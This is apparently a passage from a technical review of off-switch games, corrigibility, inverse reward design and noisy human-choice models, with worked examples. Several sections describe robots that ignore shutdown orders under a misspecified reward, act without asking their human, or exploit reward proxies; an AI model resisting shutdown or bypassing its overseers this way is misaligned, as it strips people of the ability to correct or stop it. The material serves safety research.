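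Wängberg and colleagues present this as a complete answer for any belief and any human policy, which is too strong. Their proof multiplies her average accuracy by the average stakes, which is valid only if her accuracy doesn't depend on how good or how bad the action is, but under the Boltzmann rule it does. Suppose U is +1 or +9 with probability 0.35 each and −3 with probability 0.3. At τ = 3, calculating Δ from its definition gives +0.36, but calculating it from the five numbers gives −0.16. The second calculation assumes she is equally likely to veto the +1 action and the +9 action, when nearly all of her mistaken vetoes are of the +1 action.

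Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, object to this model for different reasons. They find a human who minimises her own utility counterintuitive, and they point out that the robot never learns what she prefers. The first objection isn't serious, because with only two options, choosing wrongly is the same behaviour as minimising utility. The robot's failure to learn is a real gap. In their own version, the human first sends the robot a set of comparisons, such as preferring one amount of butter in a risotto to another. The robot estimates her utility function from these, tracks how uncertain the estimate is, and then decides whether to ask her about a new recipe.

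The human's errors come from normally distributed noise instead of the Gumbel noise behind the Boltzmann rule. The main conclusions still hold: an uncertain robot always does best by deferring to a rational human, a robot that is certain never defers to a noisy human, and an uncertain robot with a noisy human has to calculate whether deferring is better. In the rug example, the shape of the noise doesn't matter as long as it is symmetric, because Δ depends only on whether the human is right more than 70% of the time.

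Benavoli and colleagues also consider a person who makes no random errors but can't distinguish between options of nearly equal value, so she picks both. The payoff from deferring is then a pair of numbers, each reduced by a small penalty for her indecision, and the robot has to compare this pair with the single value of acting. Under a strict rule, it defers only if the worse number is at least as good as the alternatives, while under a lenient rule the better number is enough. The theory doesn't specify which rule to use, so the robot's behaviour can depend on that choice. They reach similar conclusions for a person with several competing utilities, but they show only that no alternative is clearly better than deferring to a rational human, and many options may be incomparable.

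In 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy comparisons, a robot that kept only its single best estimate of the human's utility never deferred, while robots that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. This follows from the theorem, so the simulations illustrate the result but don't test it independently. The result matters in practice because many machine-learning models produce only a best estimate.

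### When the robot's reward function is wrong

A robot can be uncertain about an action's value and still not consider that the action might be harmful. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a single programming error can cause this. In the example, an action is worth 2 − 52θ to the human, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its value is either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases the programmer has made a sign error, and the robot instead calculates 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54.

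The faulty robot is still uncertain about θ and still learns about it from her orders. But in its model the action is worth either 2 or 54, and both are better than the 0 from shutting down. It therefore treats an order to shut down as a mistake and ignores it. In 5% of all games she loses 50, which contributes −2.5 to her expected reward. Since she can never gain more than 2, her expected reward is negative whatever she does.

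In terms of the off-switch game, the faulty robot believes that U can't be negative. Δ is then zero for a rational human and negative for anyone who might veto a good action. Carey's robot doesn't use the Boltzmann rule, but assumes that the human picks the best action more than 99% of the time and otherwise picks at random. The argument doesn't depend on this choice, because under any plausible noise model, pressing the switch can't change the probability of something the robot has already ruled out.

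Hard-coding the robot to obey shutdown orders helps at first. She can order the safe action, worth 1, and shut the robot down if it disobeys, for an expected reward of 0.9. But if the robot can avoid the situations in which the switch works, a faulty one will do so. Carey tries two repairs:

- **Rewarding shutdown:** a large reward for shutting down makes the robot shut down even when nothing is wrong, so it is useless.
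- **Indifference:** the robot receives as much for shutting down as it would have expected from continuing. This works if avoiding the switch has a small cost, but fails if avoiding it brings a small benefit, such as spare parts from the switch.

He concludes that the shutdown mechanism should be a small module that engineers can verify separately. It should work even if the reward function, the prior or the list of actions is wrong, and the robot should have a slight incentive to keep it. He thinks such a system is feasible within the CIRL framework but doesn't build one.

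Adam Gleave replies to this in a comment on *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a 2022 post he wrote with Rachel Freedman. (A "corrigible" system lets people correct it or shut it down.) He grants that misspecification is a real problem but says that any method can fail if implemented wrongly, and that as far as he knows CIRL was never presented as a solution to Carey's case. The off-switch paper does list misspecification as future work. This is a fair defence of the theorems, but it doesn't answer Carey's practical point that people need an off switch most when something else has already gone wrong.

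Gleave also connects Carey's argument to a problem that Eliezer Yudkowsky and others call fully updated deference. A robot that has learned everything it can from a person may have no uncertainty left, and by the corollary, it then has no reason to defer. This may be harmless if it has learned the person's true preferences. But if it is wrongly convinced that she loves vanilla ice cream, it can explain away her request for chocolate as a bias.

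### Repeated rounds and costly questions

The off-switch game assumes a single round and no penalty for asking the human. Freedman and Gleave change these assumptions in turn. Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and the robot has two possible actions, worth −1 and +1. It proposes the first, and the human tells it to shut down. In a one-round game it would comply. With 99 rounds left, it does better to treat her order as information about the first action, stay on, do nothing for the moment and propose the second. Giving her a third response, "wait", solves this particular problem, because she can then reject a proposal without shutting the robot down, and an order to shut down means that nothing else is worth trying.

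Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation. In their game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

Longer games also make human error more likely, because a plan with many steps is harder to judge than a single action. In the model, τ grows with the length of the plan, and the incentive to defer shrinks. Freedman and Gleave suggest that people approve only plans that ask permission at each small step. This keeps each decision easy, but people have to spend time on many more of them.

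In the rug example, even a small loss of utility from asking can change whether the robot should ask. It should ask only if the loss is less than 0.76 at τ = 1, or less than 0.09 at τ = 3. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if sending messages reduces utility, a robot that is certain of the human's preferences never defers, even to a perfectly rational human.

Freedman and Gleave don't regard every failure to ask as dangerous. A robot that asked permission before rinsing each plate would be useless. In their examples, the robots that break the strict definition usually pause or look for more information, and are unlikely to carry out the action the human has just rejected. These examples are small constructed games, so they are weak evidence about how a real system would fail.

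### When the robot knows something she doesn't

The first theorem also needs the human to know everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption and keep the human perfectly rational. In their main example, a woman wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the robot knows whether the deletion program is a legacy or a modern one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the program has these payoffs:

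| | Legacy program | Modern program |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running the program is worth 0. If the robot always asks, she can't tell which program it has. With version 1.0 the average payoff is −1, so she refuses, and with version 2.0 it is +2, so she agrees. The expected payoff of always asking is therefore 1. The robot does best by running a legacy program without asking and asking only about a modern one. She then knows that any request concerns a modern program, and the expected payoff rises to 1.75. Under this policy, the robot bypasses her in half of all cases, even though she never makes a mistake.

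If one player's observations add nothing to what the other already knows, the better-informed player can safely make every decision. When each player knows something the other doesn't, giving the human more information or the robot more ways to communicate can make the robot defer less. In one example from Garber and colleagues, the robot always asks if the woman sees only the first digit of her version number. If she sees the whole number, the robot runs one type of program without asking, and the expected payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Letting the robot send her messages restores full deference if it can tell her everything it has observed. If it can send only a limited set of messages, adding one more can make it go from always asking to almost never asking.

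These results assume that the human and the robot coordinate perfectly, which requires the human to understand what the robot's silence means. But similar reversals occur with a simpler human who ignores the fact that the robot chose to ask. Garber and colleagues leave the combination of private information and noisy choice to future work.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the robot a small set of separate utilities, including one for deference that takes priority over the task, and proves that this guarantees corrigibility in an adapted version of the off-switch game. Because deference is a goal in its own right, it no longer depends on the robot's opinion of the human's judgement.

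### Several robots and one noisy human

With more than one robot, Boltzmann noise can undermine deference even when each robot would defer if it were the only one. In an example from Agrawal and colleagues, two robots each control an advertising campaign, and a marketing manager with τ = 1 can veto both. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, so the joint payoff is a weighted average of their individual payoffs. Each robot's belief about each campaign's payoff is normal with variance 1, and the mean is 0.48 for its own campaign and −0.48 for the other's.

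The threshold for deferring is 0.5, so each robot would ask the manager if the other were switched off. But if the second robot launches its campaign without asking, the first expects −0.10 from launching too and −0.18 from waiting. Waiting lets the manager run only the other campaign, which the first robot expects to lose money. The second robot reasons the same way, and if neither robot randomizes, the only stable outcome is that both launch without asking.

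If the payoffs of the two campaigns were additive, two robots that each defer alone would also defer together. The failure also depends on the manager's noise. If she never made mistakes, waiting would only give her more options to pick the best from, so neither robot could expect to do better by launching first.

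## Inverse reward design and the noisily rational designer

Carey's faulty robot ignored its off switch because a programmer had made a sign error and the robot treated the resulting reward function as correct. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose that robots instead treat the reward function a designer writes down as evidence about what she wanted. They call this function a proxy reward.

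The robot has to interpret this evidence in light of the environments the designer tested. She typically adjusts a reward function until the robot behaves well in those environments, so the result shows what she wanted there but can be arbitrary everywhere else. Engineers describe working this way. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports on eight publications whose authors explained how they had designed their rewards. In all eight cases, they had tuned a linear reward function by trial and error.

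### A designer who imagines a robot

Suppose the woman programs her household robot to carry laundry to the kitchen. Its wheels are muddy, and it can take the same three routes through the hall. Her true weights w are still −2 for each step on the rug and −1 for each step travelled. She writes down weights w̃, which may differ from w.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the exponential rule twice. The first use describes the robot that the designer has in mind, a maximum-entropy planner that picks each trajectory with probability proportional to the exponential of its proxy reward. Write F(w̃) for the average feature counts that this robot would produce in the training environment. The second use describes the designer, who picks her proxy with probability

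P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β × w · F(w̃))

The term w · F(w̃) is the average true reward the robot would earn in training if it followed the proxy, and β measures how good the human is at designing rewards.

Suppose she is deciding whether to give the rug a weight of 0 or −2. With 0, the imagined robot averages 1.575 steps on the rug per trip, and with −2 it averages 0.425. Each step on the rug lowers her true reward by 2 but saves one step of travel, for a net loss of 1, so −2 yields 1.15 more true reward per trip on average. At β = 1, she writes −2 with probability 0.76. If she didn't mind the rug, she would write 0 with the same probability. A robot that initially considers these two possibilities equally likely and then reads −2 is therefore 76% confident that she minds.

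Putting one exponential inside the other gives the designer a reason to exaggerate, because the imagined robot follows large weights more reliably than small ones. Under this model, if she could also choose a weight of −20, she would do so 54% of the time and choose her true weight of −2 only 35% of the time. Some later versions of the method assume that the robot follows the proxy perfectly, so −2 and −20 produce the same route and she has no reason to exaggerate.

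### Working back to the true reward

Bayes' rule turns the designer model into a posterior over her true weights:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w · F(w̃)) / Z(w)

Z(w) = Σ exp(β × w · F(w′))

The sum runs over every proxy w′ that she could have written.

Statisticians call this kind of likelihood doubly intractable. The posterior's normalising constant is hard to compute but cancels when an algorithm compares two candidates, whereas Z(w), like the denominator in Bayesian IRL, does not cancel. Computing each term of Z(w) also requires solving a planning problem to find F(w′), and there may be infinitely many possible proxies.

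Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. One replaces the full sum with a sum over a random sample of proxies. They found that it helped to add the candidate w itself to the sample, which amounts to assuming that the designer could have written down her true reward function. (The published formula omits the exponential from this term, apparently by mistake.)

The other approximation replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over trajectories:

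Z(w) ≈ (Σ exp(w · f(ζ)))^β

where f(ζ) is again the feature counts of trajectory ζ. This makes the posterior the same as in maximum-entropy IRL. A single demonstration with feature counts F(w̃) would have the likelihood exp(w · F(w̃)) / Σ exp(w · f(ζ)), and multiplying β of these together gives the formula above. The robot therefore works out how it would behave in training under the proxy, pretends that it has watched β demonstrations of that behaviour, and runs IRL on them. The more it trusts the designer, the more demonstrations it pretends to have seen.

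In the rug example, this approximation also gives 76%. But it can be far off if the designer had few proxies to choose from. Suppose she could write only 0 or −2, she wrote −2, and the robot is comparing true weights of −2 and −20. At β = 1, the exact model gives odds of 1.3 to one for −20, because someone who hated a dirty rug that much would never write 0. The approximation gives odds of about 1,400 to one for −2. It has the robot act as if it had seen a demonstration with 0.425 steps on the rug, which would be very unlikely from someone who hated dirtying it. But those steps come from the randomness of the imagined robot, and neither proxy would have prevented them.

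### Terrain the designer never tested

Now suppose someone paints part of the floor in a second hall. The robot can detect wet paint, but the training hall had none, so the woman left the weight for paint at 0. A robot that follows the proxy literally will drive through the paint if that is the shortest route.

Under inverse reward design, the exponent for any proxy w′ is β times

w · F(w′) = w(rug) × F(rug) + w(step) × F(step) + w(paint) × 0

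The last term is zero for every proxy she could have written, because no trajectory in the training hall touches paint. The paint weight drops out of both the numerator and Z(w), so the likelihood of the proxy doesn't depend on it. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for the paint weight equals its prior for any β.

The result would be different if the training hall had contained wet paint and the robot had driven around it. Some proxies would then have sent the robot through the paint, and her choice of a proxy that didn't would be evidence that she dislikes it.

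The same argument covers some cases of reward hacking, where a robot collects reward in a way the designer didn't intend. Suppose two sensors always agree in training. Their features then have the same average under every proxy, so the likelihood depends only on the sum of their weights. The robot therefore remains uncertain about which sensor the designer cared about when the sensors later disagree.

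The paint weight would stay at its prior under any model, exponential or not, in which the designer judges proxies only by the training behaviour they produce.

### Why the robot also needs to be cautious

A robot that keeps the prior can still drive through the paint. Suppose the prior gives equal probability to paint weights of −10, 0 and +10. In the second hall, the short route takes four steps, one of them through paint, and the way round takes six. The average paint weight is 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward compares −4 with −6 and drives through the paint, just as the literal robot does. Maximising expected reward over a posterior is the same as planning with its mean, which discards the uncertainty.

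Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use risk-averse planning. Their robot draws a sample of weights from the posterior and picks the trajectory with the best worst case. In the worst case, the short route is worth −14 and the way round is worth −6, so the robot goes round. It would also go round if the new terrain were valuable. They acknowledge that such a robot would avoid a giant pot of gold.

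A worst-case comparison also needs a reference point. Measured relative to the short route, the way round is worth −2 minus the paint weight, or −12 at worst. The short route is worth 0 by definition, so the same robot would now drive through the paint. Subtracting the same features from both routes doesn't affect the posterior or a robot that maximises expected reward, but it can reverse a worst-case decision.

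The researchers compared three reference points: the starting state, the average feature counts from training, and a measure of how much reward was available overall. The training averages worked best, probably because the training and test maps were similar. They also found it safer to take the worst case separately at each step than over the whole trajectory. At each step, a sampled set of weights has to give a low reward to only one kind of terrain to make the robot avoid it, whereas a worst case over the whole trajectory needs a single set that gives low rewards to all of them.

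### The Lavaland experiments

The test environment, Lavaland, is a grid with four types of terrain: target, dirt, grass and lava. The robot should reach the target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. Training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. Test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured the share of runs in which the robot touched lava, and compared a literal robot with robots that each used one of the two approximations.

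There were four conditions:

| Condition | What the robot observed | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | One indicator for each type of terrain | Drawn at random |
| Reward hacking | Two sensors, three indicators each; lava looks like grass to one and like the target to the other | Drawn at random |
| Raw observations | 50 numbers per cell, with no lava indicator | Linear regression on 1,000 examples of the three safe terrains |
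| Classifier | Output of a classifier trained on the safe terrains | Fixed: +1 target, +0.1 dirt, −0.2 grass |

The regression in the third condition was fitted to the same three fixed values. In the first three conditions, the robots that used inverse reward design largely avoided lava and did better than the literal robot. All the robots did worse with the classifier, because it sorts each cell into a familiar category before the robot evaluates it and is fairly likely to misclassify at least one lava cell as the target.

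The experiments support reading a proxy in context, but they are not evidence that designers follow the exponential rule. No study participant wrote a reward function. A designer who picks a proxy uniformly at random has β = 0 in the model. The robots avoided lava mainly because the training maps had none, and this would protect them under many other designer models too. The researchers also chose their planning method through a preliminary comparison that used the features of the first two conditions, so the results may somewhat overstate how well the method performs.

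### A designer with a habit

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list their designer model as one limitation because it assumes that errors are independent. They hoped to study designers with systematic biases and to run experiments with people.

Suppose the woman in the rug example does mind a dirty rug, but when she tests the robot she watches how quickly it arrives and overlooks the marks it leaves. She programs it for five similar halls, one at a time, and gives the rug a weight of 0 in each. At β = 1, the robot treats each 0 as evidence of 3.2 to one that she doesn't mind. If it assumes her errors are independent, it multiplies these odds and gets about 315 to one. Starting from even odds, it ends up assigning a probability of only 0.3% to her minding a dirty rug.

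A designer with random errors would make this mistake in all five halls less than once in 1,000 times. But a designer with this habit makes it every time, so the last four halls add almost no information. Trusting her more makes the problem worse, since at β = 3 a single hall gives odds of 32 to one. Risk-averse planning also offers little protection. If the robot samples 100 sets of weights from its posterior at β = 1, there is only a 27% chance that any of them penalises the rug correctly.

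The paint result doesn't help here because the rug was present in every training hall. The method protects the robot only from what the designer never tested, not from what she tested and misjudged. A better model of the designer could help. If the robot allowed a 10% chance that she always overlooks the rug, then after all five halls it would still assign a 24% probability to her minding.

Disagreement between sources can be a sign that one of the robot's models is wrong. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, consider someone who says they want avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. Multiplying the likelihoods of the statement and the behaviour can make every candidate reward improbable, so the posterior means little. Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, keeps a broader range of rewards, including those that lead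 to behaviour between what the two sources recommend. But they note that the more the robot relies on points where the sources agree, the less protection it has when those sources are wrong, which is a concern for the woman's five proxies because they agree perfectly.

### Separate rewards for separate environments

In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) put the designer model to practical use and tested it with people. Designers often find that a change that fixes the robot's behaviour in one environment breaks it in another. With this method, they write a separate reward function for each environment, and the method multiplies the likelihoods to infer a common one. The paint result helps explain why this works. If an environment has no gravel, the robot learns nothing from the gravel weight specified there and learns about gravel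 from the other environments instead.

"Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer" reports user studies with 30 people recruited online for a grid-world task and 60 for a simulated robot arm moving around a person and a vase. Participants used sliders to set the reward weights, either separately for each environment or for all environments together. Designing separately took 51% less time on average, and the resulting rewards had 70% less regret in new environments. In three follow-up experiments with 80 people each, the averages were 26% less time and 44% less regret. The advantage was clearest when each environment contained three or four of the five types of terrain.

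In a more direct test of inverse reward design, Ratner and colleagues applied its inference to the reward functions that participants had written for all the grid worlds together. Regret fell but remained higher than with separate design. This is evidence that the method can improve on taking the rewards people write literally. But the experimenters showed participants the desired trajectory, so participants had no chance to overlook something they cared about, as the woman does with the rug. The robot also planned with its posterior mean, so the studies did not test risk-averse planning.

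### Asking the designer for more

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) addresses a different gap, preferences that the designer forgot to specify. Suppose Alice programs an agent to buy plane tickets. She would pay $5 extra to avoid a stop and $3 extra to avoid an overnight flight. After she adds a penalty for stops, the agent correctly picks a $7 nonstop flight in training, and she never notices that she forgot about overnight flights. With inverse reward design, the agent is uncertain about overnight flights but can't learn what she prefers.

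Their solution is to have the agent select a few reward functions and ask the designer to choose between them. In one pair, both reward functions ignore stops, but the first would lead the agent to buy a $6 overnight flight and the second an $8 daytime flight. Neither is the best flight available, but choosing the second reveals that she dislikes flying overnight. Even a perfectly rational designer who picks from a full list of proxies reveals only which one is best, while repeated choices between pairs can reveal the order of the whole list. Small queries also take less computation, because Z(w) then sums over only a few proxies.

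In simulations with flights and a grid world, as few as five small queries led to better performance in new environments than the original method. Mindermann and colleagues generated the designer's answers from the exponential model, so the simulations show how informative the queries are if designers follow that model.

In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) have the robot propose new environments instead. It looks for those where the designer's next proxy would be most informative about her true reward, which tend to be those where the current reward fails. In one case, the simulated car crashed on an almost empty road with two other vehicles. They tested the method with 14 robotics experts from their own institution, who designed rewards for their preferred style of driving. The resulting cars broke fewer of seven rules, such as those against collisions and leaving the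 road, than when the experts worked on random or especially crowded roads. This result supports the method of choosing environments more than the exponential model of the designer, since He and Dragan scored the cars' driving and not how well the model predicted the experts' proxies.

### Research from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly looked for other ways to handle flawed proxies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) corrects a proxy using feedback and assumes that the proxy is too optimistic. The exponential model makes no such assumption about the direction of the designer's errors. When the researchers broke the optimism assumption in a grid world by penalising harmless states, their method still outperformed other ways of repairing the proxy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains the agent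 against a range of possible proxies instead of correcting one.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, raise a more basic objection to relying on what a designer writes in advance. They prove a lower bound on how much information a fixed reward function must contain for a very capable agent to optimise it safely. The bound is the product of a factor that grows with the number of bits needed to identify a safe outcome and a factor that is roughly the number of safe outcomes the agent needs in reserve, since any one of them may be unattainable. They argue that the reward function for a capable coding agent would have to contain an impractically large amount of information.

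The argument could extend to inverse reward design, because the mean of the posterior is also a fixed reward function built from what the designer wrote. But the theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes, or of different groups of outcomes, are independent. In Lavaland, a robot that learns the weight on grass also learns something about every path that crosses grass, so the bound doesn't apply there. Marklund and colleagues suggest that agents should keep updating their reward function and ask the designer about outcomes they are unsure of.

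No study from these two years appears to have tested directly whether designers choose proxies by the exponential rule. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) collected the kind of data such a test would need. Eleven reinforcement-learning practitioners chose between reward functions that other people had written, trying to match a domain expert's ranking of 12 trajectories. The researchers generated that ranking from a known measure of success, so they could calculate how much true reward each choice would earn and check whether mistakes that lost more reward were rarer.

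## One formula for many kinds of feedback, and its noise level

Inverse reward design applies the exponential rule to a designer who writes a reward function, and the off-switch game applies it to a person deciding whether to press a button. Jeon and colleagues point out that these cases have the same structure, which also fits many other ways people show robots what they want. They call this structure reward-rational choice. It lets a robot combine different kinds of evidence in one calculation, but the robot needs to know how noisy each kind is.

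### Options and the trajectories they stand for

A reward function scores trajectories, so a robot can't use it directly to score a push or a shouted instruction. Jeon and colleagues therefore describe each kind of feedback by two things. The choice set C contains everything the person could have done, and the grounding ψ maps each option to the trajectory it stands for, or to a probability distribution over trajectories. She then picks option c with probability

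P(c | r, C) = exp(β × E[r(ψ(c))]) / Σ exp(β × E[r(ψ(c′))])

where E is an average over the trajectories that an option stands for and the sum runs over the choice set.

| Feedback | What she could have done | What the robot scores |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Show any route | The route she shows |
| Comparison | Pick either of two routes | The route she picks |
| Correction | Push the robot by any amount | The planned route, bent to pass through the new position |
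| Off switch | Press it or do nothing | Stopping for good, or the rest of the planned route |

The robot knows the choice set in a comparison because it presented both routes, but in a demonstration it has to assume which routes the woman had in mind, and it may get this wrong. In the hall at β = 1, a demonstration of the way round the rug favours her true weights over indifference by two to one, just as her ordinary walks did. If she picks that route over the straight one in a comparison, the evidence is slightly weaker, at 1.8 to one, because there was only one alternative.

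Suppose the robot is heading straight across the rug and she corrects it by pushing it sideways. The push changes its position at one moment, and the grounding bends the rest of the route smoothly while keeping the start and end fixed. If a small push leads over the corner and a large one leads round the rug, the formula gives each push the same probability as a demonstration of the resulting route. But the formula ignores the effort of pushing. If she gives only a small push because the robot is heavy, the robot will underestimate how much she minds a dirty rug.

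Jeon and colleagues extend the one-shot off-switch game to robots that are partway through a task. Suppose the robot has taken one step and is about to drive straight across the rug. Stopping there is worth −1 and continuing is worth 0, so at β = 1 she presses the switch with probability 0.27. If a step on the rug cost her 5 instead of 2, continuing would be worth −6 and she would almost certainly press it. A press therefore favours the higher cost by 3.7 to one, while doing nothing favours the lower cost by about 109 to one if she was watching.

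Spoken instructions fit the formula too. "Do not go into the water" is consistent with standing still, but a person who wanted the robot to stand still would probably have said so. The robot can infer this because the choice set includes the other things the person could have said. Even the state of a house can count as a choice. If a carpet on the shortest route to the kitchen shows no wear, people have probably been avoiding it.

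A person who can push the robot, talk to it or switch it off also chooses which of these to do. Jeon and colleagues call this the meta-choice and apply the same rule to it. If she switches the robot off when she could have pushed it, the robot can infer that stopping was better than a small change of course.

They acknowledge that the formalism won't fit every kind of feedback. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) uses it to describe six kinds, including numerical ratings. But its grounding maps every rating of a trajectory to that same trajectory, so the exponential rule alone would make all ratings equally likely and therefore uninformative. The robot needs another rule that connects the number to the reward. *MAVRL* (2026), which also learns from several kinds of feedback, simulates presses of a stop button with a different model, in which the chance of a press depends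 on how much reward the robot has already lost.

### Why the formula is convenient

At a finite β, every option has some probability of being chosen, so a single odd choice never rules out the true reward. If the woman always chose perfectly, each piece of feedback would rule out every reward function inconsistent with it. If she then preferred one route on Monday and the other on Tuesday, only reward functions that value the two routes equally would remain.

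The rule is also easy to fit if the reward is linear in the features and the choice set doesn't depend on θ. The log-likelihood of choosing c is then

β θ · f(c) − log Σ exp(β θ · f(c′))

where f(c) is the feature counts of the trajectory that c stands for. The first term is linear in θ, and the logarithm of a sum of exponentials is convex. Subtracting a convex function from a linear one gives a concave function, which has no local peaks below its highest value. An algorithm that keeps moving uphill therefore can't get stuck at a poor estimate. A designer loses this guarantee by representing the reward with a neural network, or by using Q-values as in Bayesian IRL, because the best plan changes with θ.

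If the signals are independent given the reward, their probabilities multiply:

P(c₁, …, cₙ | r) = P(c₁ | r, β₁) × … × P(cₙ | r, βₙ)

The logarithm of the product is a sum of concave functions, so it is also concave. Jeon and colleagues give each signal its own β. Many applications use the same β for all signals, so that one number describes how reliably the person chooses.

With two options, the rule becomes the Bradley–Terry model, which developers use to train language models from people's comparisons of two outputs. The usual version sets β to 1, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023).

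### Obedience and a wrong β

In "Should Robots be Obedient?", Milli and colleagues study what happens when a robot that takes orders assumes the wrong β. In each round of their game, a Boltzmann-rational human orders an action and the robot decides whether to carry it out. The robot estimates θ from all the orders so far and takes the best action under that estimate. Its actions don't affect later rounds, so it never gains by trying an action just to learn from it.

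A robot's obedience is the probability that it follows an order, and its autonomy advantage is the extra reward it earns on average compared with a robot that always obeys. A robot can gain an advantage only by sometimes disobeying. The optimal robot acts on the mean of its posterior over θ and never does worse on average than an obedient one. The optimal robot obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational. If the robot's estimate converges to the true θ, its advantage eventually reaches the maximum possible, and it obeys only optimal orders. A noisier human leaves more room for improvement in the long run, but the robot learns more slowly from her.

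These results assume that the robot has the right model of the human. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot that uses the maximum-likelihood estimate of θ takes the same actions even if it assumes the wrong β, because the likelihood depends only on the product βθ. If the robot assumes β = 2 when the true value is 1, every estimated weight comes out half as large, and halving every weight doesn't change which action is best. Maximum-entropy IRL is the same as maximum likelihood with β = 1, and Milli and colleagues suggest it may work well in practice because getting β wrong doesn't change the robot's actions.

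A Bayesian robot has no such protection, because its prior depends on how large the weights are. In the washing-machine example, the prior favoured the wash, so the robot overrode the woman's objection when β was low. A maximum-likelihood robot ignores the prior. For any β above zero, her objection is more probable if the wash would be a mistake, so this robot always leaves the rug alone. Milli and colleagues prove more generally that if any robot that acts on an estimate of θ would follow the first order it receives, the maximum-likelihood robot would too. They see this as a reason to prefer maximum likelihood, since it errs on the side of obedience at the start. But a self-driving car built this way would be just as inclined to obey a first order from a toddler.

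The rescaling argument also requires every part of the reward to be unknown. Suppose the detour round the rug is worth 2 to the woman and uses electricity that the robot knows costs her 1.5. If the robot assumes β = 2 when the true value is 1, it estimates that the detour is worth only 1, which is less than the electricity costs, and drives across the rug.

### When the robot is missing a feature

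Even a maximum-likelihood robot will refuse an order that looks wrong under every θ. In the hall, cutting the corner is halfway between the other two routes in both steps on the rug and total steps. No weights on these two features can make it better than both of the others, although some make all three tie. If the woman wants the robot to cut the corner because a fragile vase stands beside the long way round, a robot with no feature for the vase cannot make sense of her order.

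Milli and colleagues simulated this problem with 10 actions, 10 relevant features and a human with τ = 2, or β = 0.5. They drew the weights and feature values from normal distributions, and gave the robot either too few features or too many. With irrelevant extra features, the robot was more obedient than it would have been with the correct model, but it eventually reached the maximum advantage. It was less obedient than it should have been when features were missing, and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. For example, a robot with only one feature can only choose the action with the most or the least of it, so it would refuse at least eight of the ten possible orders.

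They also propose a way for the robot to notice the problem. It obeys the first ten orders and checks whether it would have followed each one if that order had come first. With the right features, it almost always should have. If too many orders fail this check, the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than the ordinary maximum-likelihood robot when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't. But the simulated human always followed the Boltzmann rule, so these results don't show whether the check works with people who make other kinds of mistakes.

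### When signals disagree

The protection against a wrong β disappears once the robot combines signals with different noise levels. Suppose only two routes are open, round the rug (A) and straight across it (B). The woman answers four comparisons and picks A in three of them. She then steers the robot through the hall four times with a joystick and takes B three times. Write d for the reward of A minus the reward of B, and β₁ and β₂ for the rationality parameters of the comparisons and the demonstrations. The log-likelihood is

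3 log σ(β₁d) + log σ(−β₁d) + log σ(β₂d) + 3 log σ(−β₂d)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). Its slope at d = 0 is β₁ − β₂. Since the function is concave, its peak is at a positive d if β₁ is larger and at a negative d if β₂ is larger.

| β assumed for comparisons | β assumed for demonstrations | Estimated d | Route the robot thinks she prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.21 | Round the rug |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Neither |
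| 1 | 3 | −0.21 | Straight across |

Doubling both values of β just halves d, so the robot can be wrong about the overall noise level without harm, as long as it knows which signal is noisier. More data with the same proportions would not help, because 300 out of 400 gives the same estimates as 3 out of 4. The robot also cannot work out the two values of β from these choices, because treating the demonstrations as pure noise fits the data exactly as well as treating the comparisons as pure noise. It needs other information, such as how hard the joystick is to use.

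### Measuring β

Ghosal and colleagues (2023) tested whether measuring β is worthwhile. They note that earlier researchers usually either left β out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or used one fixed value for every kind of feedback. Their method first estimates β in a calibration phase. The experimenters give a person a reward function, such as points for each colour of tile, and ask for feedback as if the person wanted to maximize that reward. Since the reward is known, only β has to be estimated, and the robot picks the value that makes the feedback most probable.

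Ghosal and colleagues simulated a robot learning about a 10-by-10 grid with tiles of four colours. The robot fitted β using four known reward functions, with five pieces of feedback on each, and then received five pieces of feedback about an unknown one. They measured regret on a scale where 0 means the robot did as well as if it knew the true reward, and 1 means it did no better than acting at random. When the feedback was very noisy, fitting β clearly worked better than assuming β = 1, and about as well as knowing its true value.

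This doesn't contradict the theorem about maximum-likelihood robots. Ghosal and colleagues' robot acts on its posterior mean and considers 1,000 possible reward functions, all scaled to the same length, so it can't compensate for a wrong β by scaling all its weights up or down.

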